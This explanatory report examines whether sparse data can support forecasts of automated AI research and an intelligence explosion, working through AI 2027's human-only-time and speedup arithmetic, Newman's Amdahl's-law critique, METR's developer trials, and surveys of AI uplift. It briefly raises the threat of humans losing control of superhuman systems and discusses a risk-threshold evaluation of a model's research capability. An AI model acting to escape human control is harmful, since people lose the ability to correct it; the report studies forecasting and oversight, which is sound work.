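# Whether sparse historical data can support forecasts of automated AI research and an intelligence explosion

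## What is being forecast and which observations are missing

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of developing AI, from proposing ideas and writing code to running experiments and analyzing the results. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Forecasters ask when AI systems will take over AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and how fast it would run. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that in such an explosion, AI capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, and humans could lose control of superhuman systems. They also think benefits such as medical cures could arrive years or decades sooner.

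AI research is already partly automated. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code being merged into the company's codebase. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August of that year. Nobody has yet observed full automation or what comes after it.

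### The feedback loop

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought this would unquestionably lead to an explosion.

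Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the first improvement is 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up Good's argument and treated the growth from reinvesting intelligence in this way as an open problem.

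In the modern version of the loop, as Chan and colleagues describe it, AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at research. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

The first step could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate also assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, which might be false.

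Most of the debate concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. A company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Software progress could still slow because new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more.

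Full automation of AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full automation from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor or hardware. AI systems could do all the research without producing this acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose faster than the automated workforce grew. Economists express this balance as the returns to research effort, r.

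The older term "recursive self-improvement" blurs these distinctions. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, note that some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or for AI development that needs no humans. Under the loosest definition, it has already happened. Two forecasters who give different dates for it may therefore be using different definitions rather than disagreeing about what will happen.

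### Dividing human-only time by speedup

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion come down to one division:

calendar time = human-only time ÷ research speedup

Human-only time is how long human researchers would need to reach a given AI milestone without help from AI. The research speedup is how many times faster AI progress is with AI help than without it. If a milestone would take five human-only years and AI speeds up research by a factor of five, it takes one calendar year.

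Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out the method in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, their scenario of rapid AI progress. Their milestones include an AI system that outperforms the best human coders and, later, one that outperforms the best human AI researchers. To estimate how long humans alone would take to get from the first to the second, they imagine that humanity has the coder but may not use it for research. They also hold the number of researchers and the hardware fixed.

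They define the speedup with a similar thought experiment, as the number of weeks of work without modern AI that would equal one week of work with it. Researchers in the no-AI world may still study AI systems as experimental subjects, for example, but may not ask them for ideas or code.

The speedup differs from uplift, the gain in one worker's productivity from using AI. A programmer who writes code 100 times faster does not make research 100 times faster, because experiments still have to run and someone has to interpret them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding gains of about that size would make research as a whole 5 times faster.

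A single speedup is only good for a short stretch, since the AI systems improve along the way. Take the five human-only years again. If the speedup is 5 for the first half of the work and 10 for the second half, the first half takes six months and the second takes three, for a total of nine months instead of twelve. For a smooth exponential rise from a to b over the course of the work, the calendar time is

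human-only time × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

which comes to a little under nine months for a rise from 5 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland do something similar in a simulation, interpolating exponentially between the speedups they expect at each milestone. The feedback loop enters the arithmetic here. A forecaster who holds the speedup constant has assumed that better AI does not help research any more than the old AI did, and one who lets it climb has assumed that nothing gets in the way.

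Errors in the two estimates also multiply. Suppose the human-only time and the speedup could each be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. The one-year forecast then ranges from about six weeks, if both errors shorten it, to nine years, if both lengthen it. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range at the same level of confidence shrinks to about eleven weeks to just under five years. That is still too wide for most planning, and a factor of 3 is a modest error to assume for quantities that nobody has measured.

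### Why direct data do not exist

No one has reached the milestones in question, so no one has observed how long it takes to reach them. Even once they are reached, the calendar time alone will not reveal how long the work would have taken humans without AI or how much AI sped it up. If an AI company crosses the gap between two milestones in one year, the gap could have been five human-only years with a speedup of 5 or, equally well, twenty human-only years with a speedup of 20. A forecaster needs to know the human-only time and the speedup separately to forecast the next gap.

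A comparison group working without AI would help, but almost none remains. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. By the summer of 2026, Chan and colleagues could quote OpenAI as saying it used AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google as saying it did so in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Experimenters can still withhold AI from some staff for some tasks, but running a whole leading laboratory without AI for several years to measure its progress would ruin the laboratory.

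No intelligence explosion has occurred. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger one, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. METR's researchers think the most uncertain link in the loop is how much an increase in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is not enough evidence to extrapolate from.

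AI companies have some useful data internally. Chan and colleagues want to know how each company divides its research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. Outsiders could estimate the returns to research effort much better with those figures, but they would still have no intelligence explosion to check the estimates against.

### Few observations, proxies and other regimes

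In place of direct data, forecasters use what they have, and it falls short in different ways.

Sometimes there are few observations. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. If the eight answers came from a random sample, a 93 percent confidence interval for the median opinion would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, which is nearly the whole spread. Friends are not a random sample, so even this interval understates the uncertainty. More respondents would narrow the interval.

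Other data measure only a proxy for the quantity of interest, a problem that more observations would not fix. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much output as without AI. But these were people's beliefs about their own uplift, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. The company's count of merged code per engineer, which rose eightfold, doesn't depend on opinion but is probably further off, since it measures quantity rather than quality. When METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, it likewise warned that its index covered easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real gain, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

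A proxy can be badly wrong in level and still be useful. Economists who estimate returns to research effort have used the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for research labor. If that number is always half of the true workforce, the estimate is unaffected, because it depends on growth. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimate goes wrong when the number of people left out of the count grows at a different rate from the number included.

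Plentiful, accurate data can also come from a different regime, meaning conditions in which the relationship of interest may differ. For example, AI algorithms improved while computing power was growing fast, but a software-driven explosion would by definition happen without that growth. Some past improvements depended on it. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high computing power but fairly small ones at low computing power. Chan and colleagues conclude that this dependence would bias estimates of r upward.

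The economic models have the same weakness. Researchers validated them on growth of a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion could bring double-digit rates or higher. The old data don't show whether a relationship will hold outside their range, though an experiment under the new conditions might, such as one that holds computing power fixed.

Forecasters who lack precedents often use a reference class, a set of past cases they judge similar enough to the new one to base a forecast on their frequencies. In choosing the class, they deliberately choose a regime. For example, engineers have long used tools powered by computer chips to design better chips, so a forecaster who groups AI with other technologies that help to improve themselves might expect steady progress. Chan and colleagues reply that AI differs in how much of the work it could take over. They calculate that full automation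 could expand the research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of U.S. researchers took seven decades to grow that much. If they are right, no past case is truly similar, and forecasters who choose a looser class are making a judgment that no frequency can justify.

### What "reliable" could mean

A forecast made from such material may be reliable in one sense and useless in another.

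One sense is calibration, which means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and the first intelligence explosion can supply only one. Good wrote in the 1965 essay that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The fact that none was built counts against Good a little, but even a well-calibrated forecaster who says 55 percent will be wrong about 45 percent of the time. People can instead test a forecaster's record on other questions and hope that the skill carries over. Surveys of technical staff raise a similar doubt. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report by Anthropic, gave little weight to Anthropic's staff survey, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier METR research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

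People often want a forecast with a narrow range, but this conflicts with calibration, which a forecaster can protect by widening the range until almost anything fits. For the last of their gaps, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80 percent interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 human-only years, though they suspect the upper end is too high. The interval may honestly reflect what they know, but it is too wide to help anyone set a date.

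A forecast can also be robust to the choice of model, meaning that different reasonable methods give about the same answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for estimating the speedup from a superhuman AI researcher and got 417, 26 and 24. They set aside 417 as too high and settled on 25. The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods include the same guessed factor of 2.5 for raising every researcher to the level of the best, and methods that share an assumption tend to agree whether or not it is true.

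The least demanding standard for a forecast is that it be good enough to choose between actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. How much evidence a government needs depends on what the measure costs. If a precaution would prevent a certain loss and costs a twentieth as much as that loss, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 5 percent, so a forecast of "somewhere between 10 and 60 percent" is enough to justify it. If the precaution costs a third as much as the loss, the same forecast leaves the decision open. Requiring AI companies to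 report how far they have automated their research, as Chan and colleagues propose, is probably closer to the low-cost end of that scale, and halting the research is much closer to the high-cost end.

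## Estimating how long unaided human researchers would take

Few forecasters have written down a human-only time. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave three in their April 2025 supplement to AI 2027 and explained how they arrived at each.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The first milestone is a superhuman coder. The supplement assumes it arrives in March 2027, and a separate forecast, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), covers when it might arrive. By definition, a company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

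The next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. If the best researcher is worth three median ones, this system is worth nine (3 × 3) of the best. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) | Research speedup | Median date (80% range) |
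|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 15% chance of zero; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence | – | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

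For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases and guess how long humans would take in each. They give a 15 percent chance that the superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25 percent chance that it will only need new training exercises, which would take humans about two years. They give a 30 percent chance that the training will need much more computing power, so that humans must first find more efficient algorithms, and a 30 percent chance that humans must solve an open scientific problem, such as how to learn from little data. They guess about five years for each of these last two cases.

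They cite the history of game-playing AI as evidence that a scientific problem would take years and not decades, and say it went from AlphaGo to EfficientZero in about a decade. It took less than six years. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and the paper on EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from very little play, came out in late 2021. Both figures fall within their range of 2 to 15 years, so the precedent does little to narrow it.

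For the second gap they use a formula. They assume that every doubling of the total effort ever spent on AI algorithms raises the value of AI labor by the same factor. By the time AI matches a company's median researcher, they estimate, the total will be about 10 years of research, counted at the 2025 rate. They guess that humans would need 5 more years to get from there to the level of the best researcher. That takes the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The gap to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so the total has to grow by that factor twice more:

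15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

The estimate depends almost entirely on the guess of 5 years, which has a range of 1 to 25. Putting 1 into the formula gives 2.3 years, and putting in 25 gives 394. The published range of 2.3 to 380 years is therefore essentially the range of the guess converted by the formula. Changing the guess from 5 to 10 triples the estimate to 60 years.

The guess of 5 comes mostly from the first gap's 4 years. The third gap uses the same formula, with a further guess that superintelligence is 1.5 jumps away, each as large as the second gap. Putting the median values into the formula gives about 80 years, and the forecast's simulation gives 95. All three human-only times therefore depend on one judgment about the first. AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later acknowledged this in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the returns to research effort in the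 old forecast as "crudely estimated" from the first human-only time.

### Compressing a century into a year

The speedups are also mostly guesses. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply the gains they expect from concentrating computing power on the most important project (1.5 to 3 times), running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), wasting fewer experiments (1.2 to 2) and designing more elaborate ones (1.1 to 1.5). They subtract a little because identical copies share blind spots. The result is 5.8, which they lower to 5. The same method produced a speedup of 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they rejected, and they see this as a reason to suspect the coder's figure is too high.

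The researcher's speedup of 25 draws on small polls. In one, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they could work with a tenth of their computing power, and their median answer was 60 percent of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because research at the leading companies uses more computing power. The adjustment is reasonable, but it halves the first factor in the calculation, from 14 to 7.

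They used their survey of friends at AI companies to get from 25 to 250. The median respondent thought that a company whose researchers all had the best research taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone had median taste. Two such jumps make a factor of about 10. The respondents had seen median and excellent researchers, but the factor applies to systems beyond any researcher they could have met. The last factor, from 250 to 2,000, is a rough estimate made the same way.

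The dates follow from the formula for a rising speedup. For the 19-year gap, as the speedup climbs from 25 to 250, the calendar time is

19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years

or less than four months, which matches the published figure. The 95-year gap takes only two months, because the speedup by then is between 250 and 2,000.

The three human-only times add up to about 117 years, allowing for the chance that the first is zero. This total only shows the rough scale, because medians can't strictly be summed. The forecast fits the work into the 13 months from March 2027 to April 2028 because it predicts large speedups from systems that nobody has built. If the speedup stayed at 5, the work would take more than 23 years.

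Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, how long it would take to get from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher. Three of them gave a combined estimate of 11.5 human-only years and one calendar year. That implies an average speedup of about 12, compared with about 63 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's own medians. The forecasters expected the work to require fewer human-only years than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but to take three times as much calendar time.

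### The bet against Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman disputed the speedups. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI cannot speed up 1 percent of AI research, the research can go at most 100 times faster, so speedups of 250 and 2,000 require AI to speed up practically everything. Newman doubts that it will, because developing a model includes tasks such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, some of which will be harder to automate than others.

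Newman also objects that each guess builds on the one before, so we should be much less confident in the final date than in any single step. The arithmetic of the 19-year gap supports this objection.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered part of the objection by arguing that an AI system with excellent research taste could more than double the pace of progress by choosing better experiments, even if carrying them out took half of the researchers' time and went no faster. Newman replied that AI would probably develop such judgment late, and that good choices could not make up for every bottleneck.

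Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed Newman's mind by pointing out that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best humans at every part of the job, including the parts that are hardest to automate. Humans would therefore not be left with a last 1 percent of the work. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but added that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach.

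This moves the difficulty from the speedup to the human-only time. For example, if cleaning medical data turns out to be very hard to automate, that delays the arrival of the superhuman researcher but doesn't slow its work afterward. The objection still applies in this form, and it applies to the estimates with the least evidence behind them. It doesn't show whether those estimates are too long or too short. One commenter who defended the forecast against Newman thought the human-only times were somewhat too long and the speedups too high, and on balance expected a slower takeoff.

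*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, uses a thought experiment to argue for large speedups. It compares an ordinary AI company, which has 4,000 staff and a year to work, with a company that has the same total computing power but only one week and 800 staff, none of them better than the ordinary company's median. If the smaller company would achieve at most a tenth as much, they argue, then a company with 200,000 world-class researchers and 50 years should achieve at least ten times as much as the ordinary one. Their best guess is about 20 times.

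The argument assumes that adding labor helps about as much as removing it hurts. A farm with 100 times less water grows far less wheat, but one with 100 times more may grow hardly any extra. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this asymmetry matters much for AI, since the field has already worked with very different amounts of computing power. Even if they are right, a speedup of 20 supports only the speedup of 25 in the table. At a constant speedup of 25, the 95-year gap would take almost four years instead of two months.

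### What could anchor a human-only time

The pace of AI research before about 2022, when researchers got little help from AI, is an obvious starting point. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* compares the three years OpenAI took to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT with the three more it took to get to its o3 model. The first of those periods is roughly the last that could count as unaided.

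But the thought experiment holds staff and hardware fixed, and both were growing fast in those years. A task that would take a staff of constant size 19 years would take less than four if that staff doubled every year and twice the staff did twice the work. Hardware grew much faster than that. Greenblatt and Lifland put the growth in research computing power at more than seven orders of magnitude in the 12 or so years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom.

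In *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks recent progress has depended too heavily on growing computing power for AI to keep accelerating itself. If he is right, unaided human researchers with fixed computing power would take longer than the historical pace suggests.

Forecasters also mean different things by "years of progress". Forethought estimates that AI software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after full automation before reaching its limits. It counts this as 6 to 16 years of progress because effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Those years include hardware growth, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's 117 years do not. Anyone who combines the years from one forecast with the speedup from the other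 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Counting past breakthroughs avoids some of these problems. If the field overcame five comparable barriers in ten years, the next one should take about two years. But with only five events, an 80 percent interval for the rate runs from one every 1.1 years to one every 4.1 years, even if breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady rate. The count is also biased because it includes only barriers that were overcome. In the AI Futures Project update, Kokotajlo named two that might still remain at the end of 2025: learning continually on the job, and learning from as little data as humans need. A list of past successes provides no information about how long those will last. The estimate also depends largely on which barriers someone judges to be "comparable".

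Researcher-hours per advance are a better measure when the staff is growing, since a year with twice as many researchers counts double. The 10 years of accumulated research in Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula is a quick estimate of this measure. It counts an hour with ten chips the same as an hour with ten thousand. It also needs an assumption about how fast problems get harder, and Kokotajlo and Lifland hold that rate fixed over the second gap even though they expect it to change. In their median case, the total effort reaches about 129 years by the time of superintelligence, so forecasters would have to estimate the difficulty of the last 119 years from the first 10.

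Another way to estimate the time is to ask researchers. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on the question's wording. Both are also calendar dates, so they already account for any help the respondents expected from AI.

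Asking for the human-only time directly is not much easier. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety, Lifland called this the biggest weakness of the method because it is hard to know how to phrase the question. Some of the numbers came from Kokotajlo's ideas, and Lifland extrapolated roughly from those to the later milestones.

### A baseline that keeps receding

In 2023, a forecaster could ask researchers how their work had gone the year before, without AI, but in December 2026 the forecaster has to ask how it would have gone after several more years without it. Suppose two people agree on the pace of unaided research in 2022, but one thinks it would have grown 10 percent a year faster than the other does. Their estimates would differ by a factor of 1.6 by 2027 and 2.6 by 2032, and later events couldn't show who was right, because researchers were using AI during those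 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the hypothetical company without AI has the staff a leading company would have had if hiring had followed its earlier trend. This is reasonable because, if they used the real staff, a company that laid off researchers after automating their jobs would seem to have a higher speedup even though its AI was no better. But the further the real company moves from the earlier trend, the less anyone knows about the hypothetical one.

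It is also getting harder to define "without AI". Kokotajlo and Lifland's rules let the researchers use AI to generate training data, but not to improve the process that generates it. That distinction was already awkward in 2025. Late in the forecast, the comparison with unaided humans stops working, because AI systems may make discoveries that humans alone never could. The human-only time for such a discovery would be infinite, and so would the speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not sure how to handle this.

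By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had stopped estimating how long unaided human researchers would take. Its new model instead simulates how coding ability, research taste and computing power feed into software progress, with some parameters fitted to the historical record. The new model's median takeoff is slower. In the old model's median case, each doubling of the speedup took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, though doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. Most of the change came from the new estimation method.

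In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten years. Some of the increase over the original estimate of one year comes from starting at an easier milestone. An automated coder only has to replace a company's human coders, while the original milestone also required thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers. Lifland expects a very fast takeoff, if one happens, to come mainly from improving research taste, but said that essentially nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI systems acquire it, which leaves a gap in the new model.

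## Measuring how much AI speeds up individual researchers

Nobody can yet check the speedups that AI 2027 predicts, but researchers can try to measure how much individual workers gain from the AI they already use. They can randomize access to AI and time the work, estimate from session transcripts how long the work would have taken without AI, ask people, or count what people produce. Results so far range from a modest slowdown to gains of more than tenfold. AI improved a great deal between the first measurement and the last, and the methods measure different things.

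### A randomized trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participating developers had worked on their large, public projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

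The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39 percent and machine learning experts 38 percent.

Earlier trials had found that AI made developers 56 or 21 percent faster, but on tasks the experimenters invented. One was a basic web server, a program that AI models have probably seen many times in training. The developers in METR's trial knew their code very well, and the AI lacked much of that knowledge. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings, and the tools are now well over a year old. The more lasting result is that the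 developers misjudged AI's effect. They could predict which tasks would take longer reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, yet even after months of work they believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut task times by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 percent increase in task time, so AI may have slowed either group down. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger.

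The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers it surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose someone has one task like that and nine others that take 2 hours either way. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer withholds the long task, the trial will show no effect. METR thinks the bias is limited because it affects a minority of developers and tasks, but a few missing tasks can matter a lot if they are the ones where AI helps most. Reanalyzing the remaining tasks can't correct for the missing ones. *Assessing heterogeneity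 in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent on the tasks where developers had expected a substantial gain.

Coding agents made even the timing of tasks unreliable. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran unattended, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A developer who ran two tasks side by side for two hours might log two hours for each, reporting four hours of work instead of two.

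METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and experiments that assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Under the all-or-none design, developers would have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of the people who rely on AI most.

### Amdahl's law and how to beat it

Some developers in the second trial said that they now chose different tasks, ones that suited AI. This complicates the whole idea of uplift.

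Take first a researcher who does the same work as before. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and does nothing for the rest, then by Amdahl's law the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 60 percent of research work 10 times faster, a 100-hour project takes 46 hours (40 for the unaided work and 6 for the rest), a speedup of about 2.2 times. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, a speedup of 2.5 times.

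But when AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, and they can gain more than Amdahl's law predicts. Suppose the researcher still spends 60 of every 100 hours on the accelerated work and now produces ten times as much of it. The value of the extra output depends on how well more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Economists often assume that value equals the product of the two outputs, each raised to the power of its share of working time. Under this assumption, value rises by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4.

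Uplift can also be measured by how long all the new output would have taken without AI. The accelerated part would have taken 600 hours and the rest 40, so the researcher did 640 hours of work in 100, an uplift of 6.4. The same researcher with the same AI therefore has an uplift of 2.2, 4 or 6.4, depending on the definition.

In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) shows that this order holds more generally:

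uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The result assumes that people divide their time to get the most value and that they know how much AI helps with each task, which the developers in the 2025 trial did not. The benefit of reassigning work also disappears if the two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions. If every experiment needs a set amount of code, extra code is useless and the speedup falls back to 2.2. METR's researchers call low-value work that people take on only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks".

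### Time savings in transcripts

Transcripts of AI sessions are easy to collect, and they record the new tasks. For a study that METR (2026) published in February, Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January. An AI model used a summary of each session to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. Deng divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The resulting time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

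Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift. When staff estimated times for 34 of the transcripts, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, and mostly too high. In a small sample of one staff member's work, about 47 percent of the estimated hours were for tasks they would not have done without AI. The person with the largest savings ran more than two agents at a time on average, while the others mostly ran one. Running more agents may be a real gain in productivity or just a way to get through more low-value tasks.

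Transcripts also leave out work done without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude, four times faster than by hand, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 2.5. Amdahl's law gives the same answer if it uses the share of time that coding took before AI, which is 16 of the 20 hours. Using coding's current share, half the day, would give only 1.6.

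Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier, core contributors each produced more than an engineer could have done by hand in 24 hours. Output that high is hard to explain without AI, but Epoch AI calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved.

### Asking the people who use it

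A survey can ask about value directly, if respondents can imagine working without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their tasks 3 times faster. Three questions about value had lower medians, between 1.4 and 2. One asked how many copies of the respondent working without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The gap between speed and value is consistent with people taking on less valuable tasks.

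Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's staff gave the lowest answers, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample is also far from random.

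Anthropic's March 2026 poll asked staff how much more they produced with AI on projects they would have worked on anyway, and the median answer was four times as much. This wording should exclude many Cadillac tasks, but it leaves open what "four times" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one reading, in which Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. Probably few respondents meant a claim that strong. Infobae reports that by October staff were claiming gains of up to twelvefold in informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

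METR gave little weight to a different staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to help show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so staff who put the chance at 1 percent had to give the same answer as those who put it at 49 percent. The survey's title and opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and a label on the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

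Five respondents initially answered above the minimum. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in summaries of these conversations, but thought that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. It also doubted that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they had barely used. Even if 16 staff chosen at random all agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

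### What eight times as much code implies

Merged code per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concluded from this rise that the productivity uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone is probably above 2.

Kwa's simplest model is the one that gave 10^0.6 above. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, code output has risen by a factor M, and AI helps with nothing else, then

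uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.8.

The model assumes a particular degree of substitution between coding and other work, so Kwa also tried a more general one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when each kind of work is of little use without the other and high when one can easily replace the other. If AI makes coding g times faster per hour and researchers divide their time in the best way, the uplift U satisfies

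U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

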